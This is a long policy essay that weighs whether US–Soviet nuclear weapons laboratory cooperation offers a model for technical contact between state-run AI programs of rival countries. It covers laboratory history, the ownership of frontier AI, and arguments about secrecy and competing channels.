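# US–Soviet nuclear laboratory cooperation as a model for contact between state AI programs

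## The weapons laboratories, their exchanges, and who owns AI development today

US–Soviet nuclear laboratory cooperation was a series of exchanges between the institutes that designed the two countries' nuclear weapons. It began in 1988, when American and Soviet specialists measured each other's underground test explosions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it grew to include joint physics experiments, security for plutonium and enriched uranium, and warhead safety. Most of it had ended by 2015.

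Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat this history as a precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the 1988 measurements as a case in which adversaries jointly developed ways to check an agreement while they continued to compete. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field.) Some also claim that governments could open such channels more easily if they owned the AI programs, as they owned the weapons laboratories. How far the comparison holds depends first on what kind of institution a weapons laboratory was and whether anything in AI resembles it.

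### What a weapons laboratory does

A weapons laboratory is a state-owned institute that designs nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, who became director of Los Alamos in January 1986, described its role as a "cradle-to-grave responsibility": its scientists conceive a weapon, help to build it, hand it over to the military and finally take it back for dismantling. Alla Kassianova, a researcher at Stanford University, quotes him in a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours. The people who designed the bombs therefore also knew how to measure an explosion and how a warhead might fail.

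The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government founded Lawrence Livermore, in California, in 1952 as a second design team to compete with Los Alamos. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, including its locks and safety devices.

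Russia has two weapons design laboratories, known by their Russian initials. VNIIEF, the institute of experimental physics at Sarov, produced the first Soviet bomb. VNIITF, the institute of technical physics at Snezhinsk in the Urals, was established in 1955 as a second centre. Both were in closed towns that Soviet maps left out. A third institute, VNIIA in Moscow, also took part in the later exchanges.

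The US government owned the American laboratories' sites, set their tasks and paid the bills, while contractors employed the staff and managed the work. The University of California held the contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore throughout the Cold War and for some fifteen years afterwards. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed Sandia until 1993, when the aerospace company Martin Marietta took over. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and it appealed partly because scientists could do government work without becoming civil servants.

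A director under such a contract answered first to the university or the company and had some research money that no official had earmarked. This let him propose initiatives and occasionally start them, but he could not act alone, because the federal government controlled secrets, foreign contacts and most of the budget.

Hecker's experience in the early 1990s suggests where the limits lay. In *Doomed to Cooperate*, an interview with Phippen (2020), he recalled returning from Russia in 1992 with a list of possible joint projects, mostly basic research with some work on nuclear safeguards. When he took it to Washington, the main response was "No way are we going to do all those things." Los Alamos and VNIIEF nevertheless ran joint experiments with very strong magnetic fields in the autumn of 1993. Closer work, on securing nuclear material, had to wait until Charles Curtis, a senior official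 at the Department of Energy, approved it in 1994.

On the Russian side, no contractor stood between the institutes and the ministry. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for the weapons complex, arranged the first visit by an American laboratory colleague inside VNIIEF's perimeter, in 1990, as a supposedly impromptu side trip from Moscow. The term "state-owned laboratory" therefore covers two rather different arrangements, and anyone who argues that state ownership makes contact easier has to specify which one they mean.

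### What lab-to-lab cooperation was

Lab-to-lab cooperation means work that the scientists and directors of two countries' laboratories arrange directly, with their governments' permission but without day-to-day government management. Kassianova describes a relationship that government agencies authorized and supervised, but that developed from the bottom up and at first had modest autonomy from the bureaucracy. In its purest form, an American laboratory signed a contract with Russian scientists and paid them out of research or discretionary funds. Thousands of specialists eventually worked on basic science, nuclear safety and security, and the conversion of military research to civilian use.

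Scientific cooperation between the laboratories differed from diplomacy because scientists could measure a magnetic field together without anyone promising anything. The two sometimes overlapped, as in Geneva in 1987, when American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 agreement to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Both governments called in senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help. The result was the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE), a pair of explosions whose size both countries would measure on site.

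The JVE rested on a formal agreement between governments, which the American negotiator C. Paul Robinson recalled as "nearly 3-inch thick". On a strict reading, it was diplomacy carried out by scientists, and lab-to-lab cooperation began in February 1992, when the directors of the American and Russian laboratories visited one another. But according to the online archive *Lab-to-Lab*, Russian and American participants agree that cooperation began with the JVE and the Geneva talks around it, which gave the two sides' weapons scientists their first chance to work together. Dating the start to 1988 rather than 1992 puts more emphasis on the role of governments and less on that of the laboratory directors.

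Inspection also differs from lab-to-lab work in that an inspector has a right to look, the host has a duty to admit him, and the purpose is to check whether the host is keeping an agreement. Laboratories that chose their own joint projects had no such right or duty, and either side could decline a subject. Several participants described secrecy in almost the same words: "We always knew where the boundary was." The JVE again falls between the two categories, because its purpose was to test measurements that later inspectors would rely on.

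Aid is the hardest of the three to separate from laboratory cooperation, because American money paid for most of the work. In principle, an aid program moves resources from a donor to a recipient, whereas the specialists Kassianova studied regarded their work as an exchange between intellectual equals. Hecker's memories support that view, at least for the science. During the 1992 visit, the Russians showed him three-dimensional calculations of implosions, the inward crushing of a bomb's core, that he thought exquisite, although he estimated that their computers were a thousand times worse than his own. They told him that the Americans had big computers and had got lazy. But in later years the laboratories also carried money from intergovernmental programs for disarmament and security, which made cooperation and aid harder to separate in the budgets than in principle.

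The main exchanges, in order of date, were these:

| Date | Exchange | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | Permissive action links | Americans made known to the Soviet side the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon |
| 1988 | Joint Verification Experiment | Both countries measured one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan |
| From 1991 | Nunn–Lugar program | The United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of the former Soviet Union |
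| February 1992 | Directors' visits | The heads of Los Alamos, Livermore, VNIIEF and VNIITF visited each other's institutes |
| December 1994 | Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) | The laboratories shared methods for protecting warheads; the agreement took effect in 1995 and lapsed in 2005 |
| 1994–99 | American–Chinese laboratory program | Weapons scientists of the two countries met on arms control and nuclear material security, until American accusations of spying |
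| 2013–15 | End of most US–Russian work | Russia let the Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse, the nuclear material security agreement ended, and a joint science centre closed its Moscow office |

### Who owns frontier AI

Companies build almost all frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. In September 2026, the developers with models ranked above the best Chinese system were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), which cited rankings by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Google is also a leading US developer. Investors own all five companies, some of which are publicly traded.

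Companies also appear to lead AI development in China. The Chinese model in that comparison was Kimi K3, from the startup Moonshot AI, which ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. The other Chinese developers that The Korea Times picked out were also companies: the startups DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the technology group Alibaba. Another developer, MiniMax, is listed in Hong Kong. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports that the company's shares rose by more than 40 percent at one point after it released its new flagship model, M4.

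China also has state-backed research institutes. The best known are the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government helped set up in 2020, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018. Both train their own general-purpose models. Of all the organizations in either country, these institutes are closest in form to the old weapons laboratories, since public authorities founded and support them and scientists run them. But the Chinese systems that have challenged American ones in the past two years came from the companies.

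Beijing vets chatbots before their public release, which gives it considerable leverage over firms it does not own. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that scholars have often characterized the Chinese approach as state-controlled, but proposes the label "managed pluralism" instead. In this report, a state AI program is a frontier development effort that a government owns or directs, so heavy regulation alone does not make a company's work a state program.

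### Does any government program qualify?

The strongest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it, and the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists all 17 of its national laboratories as participants. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which once dealt with VNIIEF, are therefore now part of the largest federal AI effort.

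The ownership and direction of Genesis are clear, but it does not include frontier development. The Department of Energy (2026) calls it an "AI-for-science effort", and the contributions its partners had promised by July 2026 included computing resources and access to foundational AI models, the large general systems on which others build. The government therefore receives frontier models from the companies that make them. The executive order does provide for new models trained on federal scientific data, but these are specialized tools. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presented the latest awards, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects, as advances in "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", a term that can mislead because these are research projects that use AI.

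The mission's funding shows the same pattern. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, acknowledged its limits in an interview for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, partly in the form of computing and model access. But both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft bill capped funding for Genesis work at about $468 million. People have compared the mission to the Manhattan Project since its launch, but the comparison fits its rhetoric better than its position, because the Manhattan Project built the bomb itself.

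Washington's other initiatives fall further short. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that this task force will consult AI companies, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others. The task force develops no models. By early December it had met the companies about carrying out a voluntary self-regulation accord they had signed in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with an independent committee to start meeting by 31 January 2027.

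Trump said in June that he was open to some form of partnership between the public and the AI companies, an idea that Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes as partial government ownership. The government's only notable holding so far is the 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel that it took in August 2025. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* says that Trump had thought about a stake in Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed offering a 5 percent stake in the company. Even if both went ahead, a shareholder of that size would not normally direct a company's research.

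No American program is a state AI program, and the Chinese institutes qualify only under a loose definition of "frontier". Hastings-Woodhouse works through a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control, but takes no view on whether this is likely or desirable. The government might not have to nationalize anything. The Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel firms to accept contracts for national defence, could perhaps produce much the same result, although lawyers dispute how far it reaches. Such a project, with public direction and private staff, would look more like Los Alamos under the University of California than like VNIIEF under its ministry.

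Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that research on verifying AI agreements could be done outside the core project, at an existing national laboratory such as Sandia, because verification technology is less sensitive than the models and so leaves more room for work with other countries. This complicates the comparison, since the US government already owns Sandia and could send its scientists to meet foreign counterparts without owning any AI developer. Those scientists would know a lot about verification but less about how the newest models are made, because the companies hold that knowledge. Would state ownership of the developers make technical channels between rivals easier to open?

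## The case that state AI programs could open technical channels more easily

There are five arguments that state ownership would make technical channels easier to open. A state program could carry out what its government had promised a rival. With one program per country, each side would have a single counterpart. A state program would not be constrained by shareholders, trade secrets or competition law. Its scientists would have the same profession and bear the same responsibility as their counterparts in the rival program. Its government would already have procedures for deciding what a rival may see. These arguments rest on different premises, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

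No published work appears to make all five. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, since she combines a government-run project with research on verification that could involve other countries, but she does not claim that government ownership would make the contact easier. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, presents the laboratories' work as a model for American–Chinese cooperation on AI safety. He is writing about scientific institutions in general, however, and does not discuss who owns them. He also places the work on nuclear material security in the Cold War, although it began afterwards. The rest of the case has to be assembled from works written for other purposes.

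### Carrying out a promise

An AI company can commit to testing its own models in a certain way, but it cannot commit other developers in its country to do the same. Its government could also block its agreements with foreign companies. If OpenAI and Moonshot AI agreed to exchange findings on dangerous behaviour, for example, either government could forbid the exchange. A state program answers directly to the government that signs international agreements. Once that government agreed to let foreign scientists take measurements, it could order the program to admit them, as the US and Soviet governments did with their nuclear test sites in 1988.

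Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this furthest. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. One of his reasons is that only a government could set up and enforce a nonproliferation regime. He would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments. A company could not make this offer because it cannot commit the United States to non-aggression.

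His timing, however, limits how far the argument supports technical contact. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". If a lead of a few months could bring a decisive military advantage, each side would be tempted to break an agreement secretly and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He contrasts this with 1980s arms control, which left both sides with thousands of warheads, so a crash program to build more would not have changed the balance. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead, say two years, and offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

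On this view, a state program makes a settlement possible near the end of the race but does little to help a channel between rough equals while the race is under way. His condition also looked easier to meet in 2024, well before Kimi K3, when he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to second-tier American ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the two sides talk earlier. If a US project paused training because of an imminent catastrophic risk, she would want the government to tell China, provide verifiable evidence of the worrying capabilities if possible, and start work on a treaty. This is probably the best example of something a state program could do and a company could not. A company can announce a pause, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt that its competitors had paused too.

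The argument is easy to overstate, because ownership gives a government power over its laboratories but not the reverse, as Hecker found when he took his list of joint projects to Washington in 1992. Governments can also talk to each other about AI without owning any of it. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, lists preparing to coordinate with adversaries as one of two core priorities for Washington. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes an intergovernmental working group that would begin with exchanges of information that require little from either side and move on to technical cooperation. State ownership would matter here only if it made promises easier to carry out than laws and contracts do.

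A looser version of the argument requires no commitments at first. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls early discussions between American and Chinese weapons scientists about warhead safety and ways to verify a test ban. He believes that such talks could have laid a foundation for more productive official ones. The Arms Control Association's *Back to the Future* recommends reviving the US–Russian laboratory work to help verify future arms agreements. In this version, scientists are useful because they prepare commitments that others make later, and it matters less who employs the scientists.

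### A single counterpart

A Chinese official who wanted to discuss the safety of American models today would have to approach at least five companies, and an understanding with one would not bind the others. If each country had a single program, the two directors could meet, as the heads of the weapons laboratories did in 1992.

The fullest comparison of one AGI project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper does not discuss technical contact with rivals, but parts of its analysis are relevant. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AGI projects however many there are, and more closely with a single one, because the government's attention is limited and "there's only one President". A foreign visitor to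 a single project could then assume that its scientists knew what their government would accept. A single project would also have no Western competitor, so it would lose less by delaying its work for a joint test.

Hadshar and Davidson are less hopeful about racing between countries. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by centralizing its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. It might also be politically harder to slow down a project founded to beat China at the moment when slowing down is crucial. Hadshar and Davidson call the net effect unclear but tentatively guess that the race would intensify. They also think centralization would probably do more harm than good overall, because it would concentrate power.

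A contributor to the online discussion *Should We Nationalize AI Development?* has the opposite intuition, that a national project would reduce racing between companies more than it would increase racing between nations, especially if it presented itself as a global effort and invited talented people from every country. The two sides differ mainly over how a rival would interpret the founding of such a project. If Beijing took it as the start of an all-out race, having a convenient counterpart in Washington would help little.

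In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that countries develop AGI jointly rather than each running its own program. He models the project on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Member countries would ban frontier training runs outside the project, which would contract development to one or more companies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone.

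China could join, but not as a founding member, and it would have to buy its stake from the 23 percent set aside for latecomers and companies. That would make it a minority investor in an American-led venture, a different arrangement from two laboratories dealing with each other as equals. MacAskill favours the idea only tentatively and has become more hesitant since first writing about it. His worries include bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power.

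### Shareholders, trade secrets and competition law

An AI company's directors answer to its investors, who paid in part for its unpublished methods. Competition law also restricts what the company may agree to with other firms. A program owned outright by the state would not have to satisfy investors or defend a market share.

Nobody seems to have applied this argument to contact with a foreign rival, although several writers make parts of it. Aschenbrenner describes AI laboratories as startups "with all the usual commercial incentives", which would have to coordinate if they wanted to give up some of their lead to solve safety problems. Castro proposes joint red-team exercises, in which researchers deliberately probe models for misuse, with strict protection of intellectual property, so he evidently expects commercial secrecy to be a concern. Hadshar and Davidson mention antitrust law,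 but as one reason AI development may not end up in a single company.

A state program would have secrets too, and employees who gave them away could go to prison. The argument therefore also depends on a government being more willing than a company to share methods that make AI safer. Castro gives some reason to think it would be. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers people far beyond the country that built it, so neither government gains when the other makes a mistake. A company bears only a small part of that harm, and sharing its methods would help its competitors.

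The argument also assumes full state ownership, which the main proposals do not include. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud computing companies. MacAskill also proposes hiring companies. Under either plan, the companies would still have investors and probably some of their trade secrets.

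### A shared profession

Hecker's history of American–Chinese contacts provides good evidence that a shared profession can help foreign scientists gain access. Ray Nix, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Yang Fujia, of Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964 and stayed in touch. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, the former director of Los Alamos, to see the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. At a dinner in Washington in 1979, Agnew had told the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang that his interest was "defense science", without knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

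These episodes are better evidence that a shared profession helps open technical channels than that state ownership does. Nix and Yang met as young academics at a Danish institute. Agnew was running a private company, General Atomics, when he saw Lop Nur, and he said he went as a private citizen.

The sense of responsibility is more closely connected with state work. At Los Alamos in December 1992, Rady Ilkaev, the deputy scientific director of VNIIEF, proposed direct, unclassified consultations on the safety of nuclear weapons. An extraordinary number of Russian warheads were then coming back from the field to await dismantling, some of them past their certified lifetime, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Ilkaev's American hosts were responsible for ageing warheads of their own and already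 accepted that the problem was real. Responsibility was only one of the Russian motives. According to Kassianova's memo for PONARS Eurasia, Moscow also supported the laboratory programs to keep a uniquely qualified workforce together through hard times.

AI researchers in the two countries already share a profession, though most of the leading ones work for companies. They build on each other's published models, and Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that one Chinese model had essentially the same design as Meta's Llama 2. For state employment to make contact easier, it would also have to make researchers feel answerable for accidents. Weapons scientists felt this partly because they were responsible for warheads from design to dismantlement, and putting AI researchers on a government payroll would not be enough to create the same feeling.

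### Deciding what a rival may see

The weapons laboratories had long experience hosting foreign visitors. Los Alamos had kept some scientific facilities outside its classified areas since the Manhattan Project. When a Chinese energy delegation came in June 1979, the laboratory presented its solar and geothermal research, took the visitors to a field site and, as Hecker recalls, kept them away from sensitive facilities and classified information. The later program with China's weapons scientists covered only nuclear material security and safeguards, not weapons technology. A company can decide which commercial secrets to reveal, but it has no authority to determine which disclosures would damage national security.

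In AI the line between safe and unsafe subjects is hard to draw, which makes such authority more valuable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Tests of whether a model could help to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also involve sensitive security information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers it less risky to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks or lessons from setting up a government safety institute. A state program could in principle bring together people who know the models and people who know the weapons secrets, and let them decide case by case which subjects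 are safe.

An error could do serious harm. Aschenbrenner believes a rival could learn the essential recipe for an advanced model in an hour's phone call. Hecker's account also suggests a gap in the procedures themselves. He thinks the Chinese visitors wanted above all to learn how American laboratories organized research. Classification rules protect particular designs and numbers well, but they do little to stop a visitor from learning how a good laboratory works.

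### What the historical record should show

No private company owned a nuclear weapons design program in either country, so the history allows no direct comparison between state and private developers. But if the five arguments are right, the advantages of state ownership should be visible in how the laboratories' contacts began, worked and ended.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
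|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a promise | Laboratories delivered what their governments had agreed, and did so quickly | Laboratories opened channels while their governments held back |
| A single counterpart | Contact moved faster when one ministry or department spoke for all its laboratories | Competing laboratories built separate channels without getting in each other's way |
| No commercial interests | Sandia, which had a commercial manager, found contact harder than Los Alamos, which had a university | Secrecy and budgets caused the trouble, whoever managed the laboratory |
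| A shared profession | Scientists proposed joint work before there was money for it, and kept in touch through political quarrels | The work arrived with American money and stopped when the money did |
| Disclosure procedures | Both sides kept to the agreed limits, and could answer a charge of leaking by pointing to them | Secrets got out, or suspicion closed a channel even though people had followed the rules |

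## The case that state ownership would hinder contact, and the case against contact itself

Some critics reject the case for state programs because they want rival AI developers to stay in technical contact and expect state ownership to hinder it. They would leave AI in private hands and let companies and universities meet their foreign counterparts. Others oppose the contact itself, whether the developer is a government program or a company, and would restrict those meetings too.

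### Secrecy

A government that took over AI development would probably do so partly to keep the technology from a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines how the United States could set up and secure a national project. It draws on 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The report neither supports nor opposes such a project, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, but it warns that weaknesses in existing data centres could doom one from the start. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, compare the task with wartime Los Alamos, where families arrived under code names. They think that protecting a model's weights would take more security than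 anyone has yet achieved. A project with that much security would admit few Chinese visitors.

A state program would also have to clear its own staff. Most American specialists in AI security work outside government, in companies, universities and research organizations, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out, and current clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. Once cleared, they must report close and continuing contacts with foreigners. This gives them reason not to email a colleague in Beijing about a published paper, which a researcher at a company can do without much thought.

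The Genesis Mission has already come under pressure of this kind. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators wrote to the energy secretary about Chinese nationals who work at or visit the department's laboratories. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the senators wanted thousands expelled because they "could compromise Genesis Mission". The letter was a request and did not change policy. But Genesis was less than two months old and does not develop frontier models, so a program that does develop them would probably face stronger demands to exclude foreigners.

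Secrecy can also create the distrust that contact is supposed to reduce. A rival that knows a classified project exists, but not what it does, has reason to assume the worst. Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries agree early not to hide their AI development, for example by banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, because otherwise they may be unable to trust each other not to run secret projects.

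None of this shows that a state program has to be secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Department of Defense, criticize the Manhattan Project as a model because it was classified, military and devoted to a single weapon. They warn that copying it "could spark exactly the kind of militarized race the U.S. wants to avoid". They still want a large government program, but they would model it on Apollo, which was public and civilian, and include careful diplomacy with China among its tasks.

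The International Space Station supports them to some extent, since American and Russian government agencies have run it together. But a frontier model is harder to open to a partner, because anyone who copied its weights would have the model. Chessen and Martell accept that the most expensive models will need protection from theft.

### Several channels instead of one

When a government owns an AI developer, a conversation between researchers is also a conversation between states. Officials have to approve the agenda and consider how an invitation will look, and a dispute about tariffs or Taiwan gives them a reason to cancel. Having only one program in each country makes contact simpler when relations are good, but it also means that cancelling the meeting ends all contact.

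American and Chinese contacts on AI give this argument some support. The two governments held an official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years then passed without another (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), although Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. Meanwhile, private experts kept meeting. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such talks, known as Track 2 talks, since October 2019. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

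Academic and commercial ties have been closer still. Ben Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have none. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical to train.

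Private channels might not survive if they carried anything valuable. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, which describes the meeting at Fudan, concedes that what outlasted the political freeze was not cooperation on AI governance "in any policy sense". Both governments would have much more reason to intervene in a joint test of an unreleased model than in a seminar on regulation.

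Private ownership does not keep politics out of such contact either. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese firms of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one, and investigated whether firms such as Moonshot had obtained advanced chips illegally. Reuters reported in *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* that the accusations could jeopardize the official dialogue then planned for September. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the analysts MacCarthy and Schonander want qualified experts to lead the technical talks and to keep them apart from disputes about export controls and open models. That separation would be harder to maintain if the experts worked for one of the governments in the dispute.

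Companies and universities can also publish their findings, which shares them without any meeting. Hadshar and Davidson suggest in their paper for Forethought that competition gives each Western developer a reason to publish safety research, because it wants to look more responsible than its competitors. Competitors also have an incentive to examine each other's systems. A single national project would have no domestic competitor and would lose both incentives. However, competition also gives developers a reason to withhold commercially valuable methods, and publication is unsuitable for findings that only one foreign counterpart should see.

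In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI and that foreigners, including rival governments, buy shares in them. One country might hold up to 20 percent, for example. The shares would give rivals votes and profits as well as a channel for contact, and might make them less inclined to race or commit sabotage. By contrast, an American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. Bostrom does not expect shareholdings on this scale to make China give up its own efforts, but he thinks they might make those efforts less urgent.

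His paper also contains a good reply to the objection that state ownership would hinder contact. Washington already controls private defence contractors through security clearances, limits on what they may tell foreign nationals, and officials stationed in their plants. It could control AI companies the same way without buying shares in them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an early sign of this, an executive order of June 2026 that began a classified process for evaluating AI models' cyber capabilities, although companies take part voluntarily.

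Secrecy therefore seems to depend more on whether a government regards AI as a military asset than on who owns the developer, so private ownership would not guarantee open channels. State ownership would probably still increase secrecy, because a government that had taken over AI for security reasons would find it awkward to relax the rules.

### The argument against contact under either owner

Opponents of contact think a rival would gain more from it than the world would gain in safety. Some of the clearest statements of their view come from people who reject it. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), describes "the prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible, though she sees a narrow opening. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose,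 reports that supporters of the race think attempts at cooperation may be "dangerously naive". Aschenbrenner comes close to this position. He dismisses an early safety treaty but would negotiate once the United States had a secure lead.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a government might see in joint safety research:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
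- It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. Specialists who jointly estimated the damage that AI could do in a cyberattack, for instance, might have to describe weaknesses in their own country's networks.
- It could give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. Someone who helped to build a tool for checking an agreement could hide a flaw in it that later let their government fake compliance.

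Sharing safety methods carries a greater risk of advancing the other side's capabilities in AI than it did with warheads, because these methods can also improve a model's performance. Unlike warhead locks, they also have commercial value, since a more reliable model is a better product.

The risk of theft is different too. A foreign scientist who saw a warhead could not take it home, and even one who memorized the design would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies them needs only suitable chips to run the model.

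Even a visitor who stole nothing could learn which researchers matter, what problems they are working on and which approaches they have abandoned. A government that sends scientists to a joint project can question them about this when they return. Such fears helped end the American laboratories' program with China in 1999, after the Cox Report, a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing weapons secrets. Ownership makes little difference to this argument, because a rival would benefit whether scientists revealed a state's military secrets or a company's commercial ones.

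Bucknall and colleagues treat the same risks only as a reason to choose subjects carefully. They consider verification research and shared safety protocols relatively suitable for rivals to work on together. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China also calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges, such as on safety evaluation. Opponents of contact would have to show that even these narrow exchanges reveal too much.

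If knowledge about AI spreads as easily as opponents of contact fear, a rival will learn most of it without any meetings. Chessen and Martell think that an attempt to lock up knowledge about AGI would probably fail. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and expects that rival AI teams would be close behind even with security like that of Los Alamos. The opponents' best answer is that the weights and unpublished methods of the newest models have not spread in the same way, and that a visiting scientist would be closer to them than someone who only reads papers. The disagreement is then about how much a well-planned meeting would reveal that publication and spying would not.

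### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Much of the case against contact rests on the claim that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters politically mainly as a weapon. AI also has no ingredient that governments can restrict as they restrict plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China. Finally, even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance.

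Klyman and Piliero (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) add that AI has no equivalent of the division between civil and military nuclear programs. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) similarly contains arguments that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, along with proposals for new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

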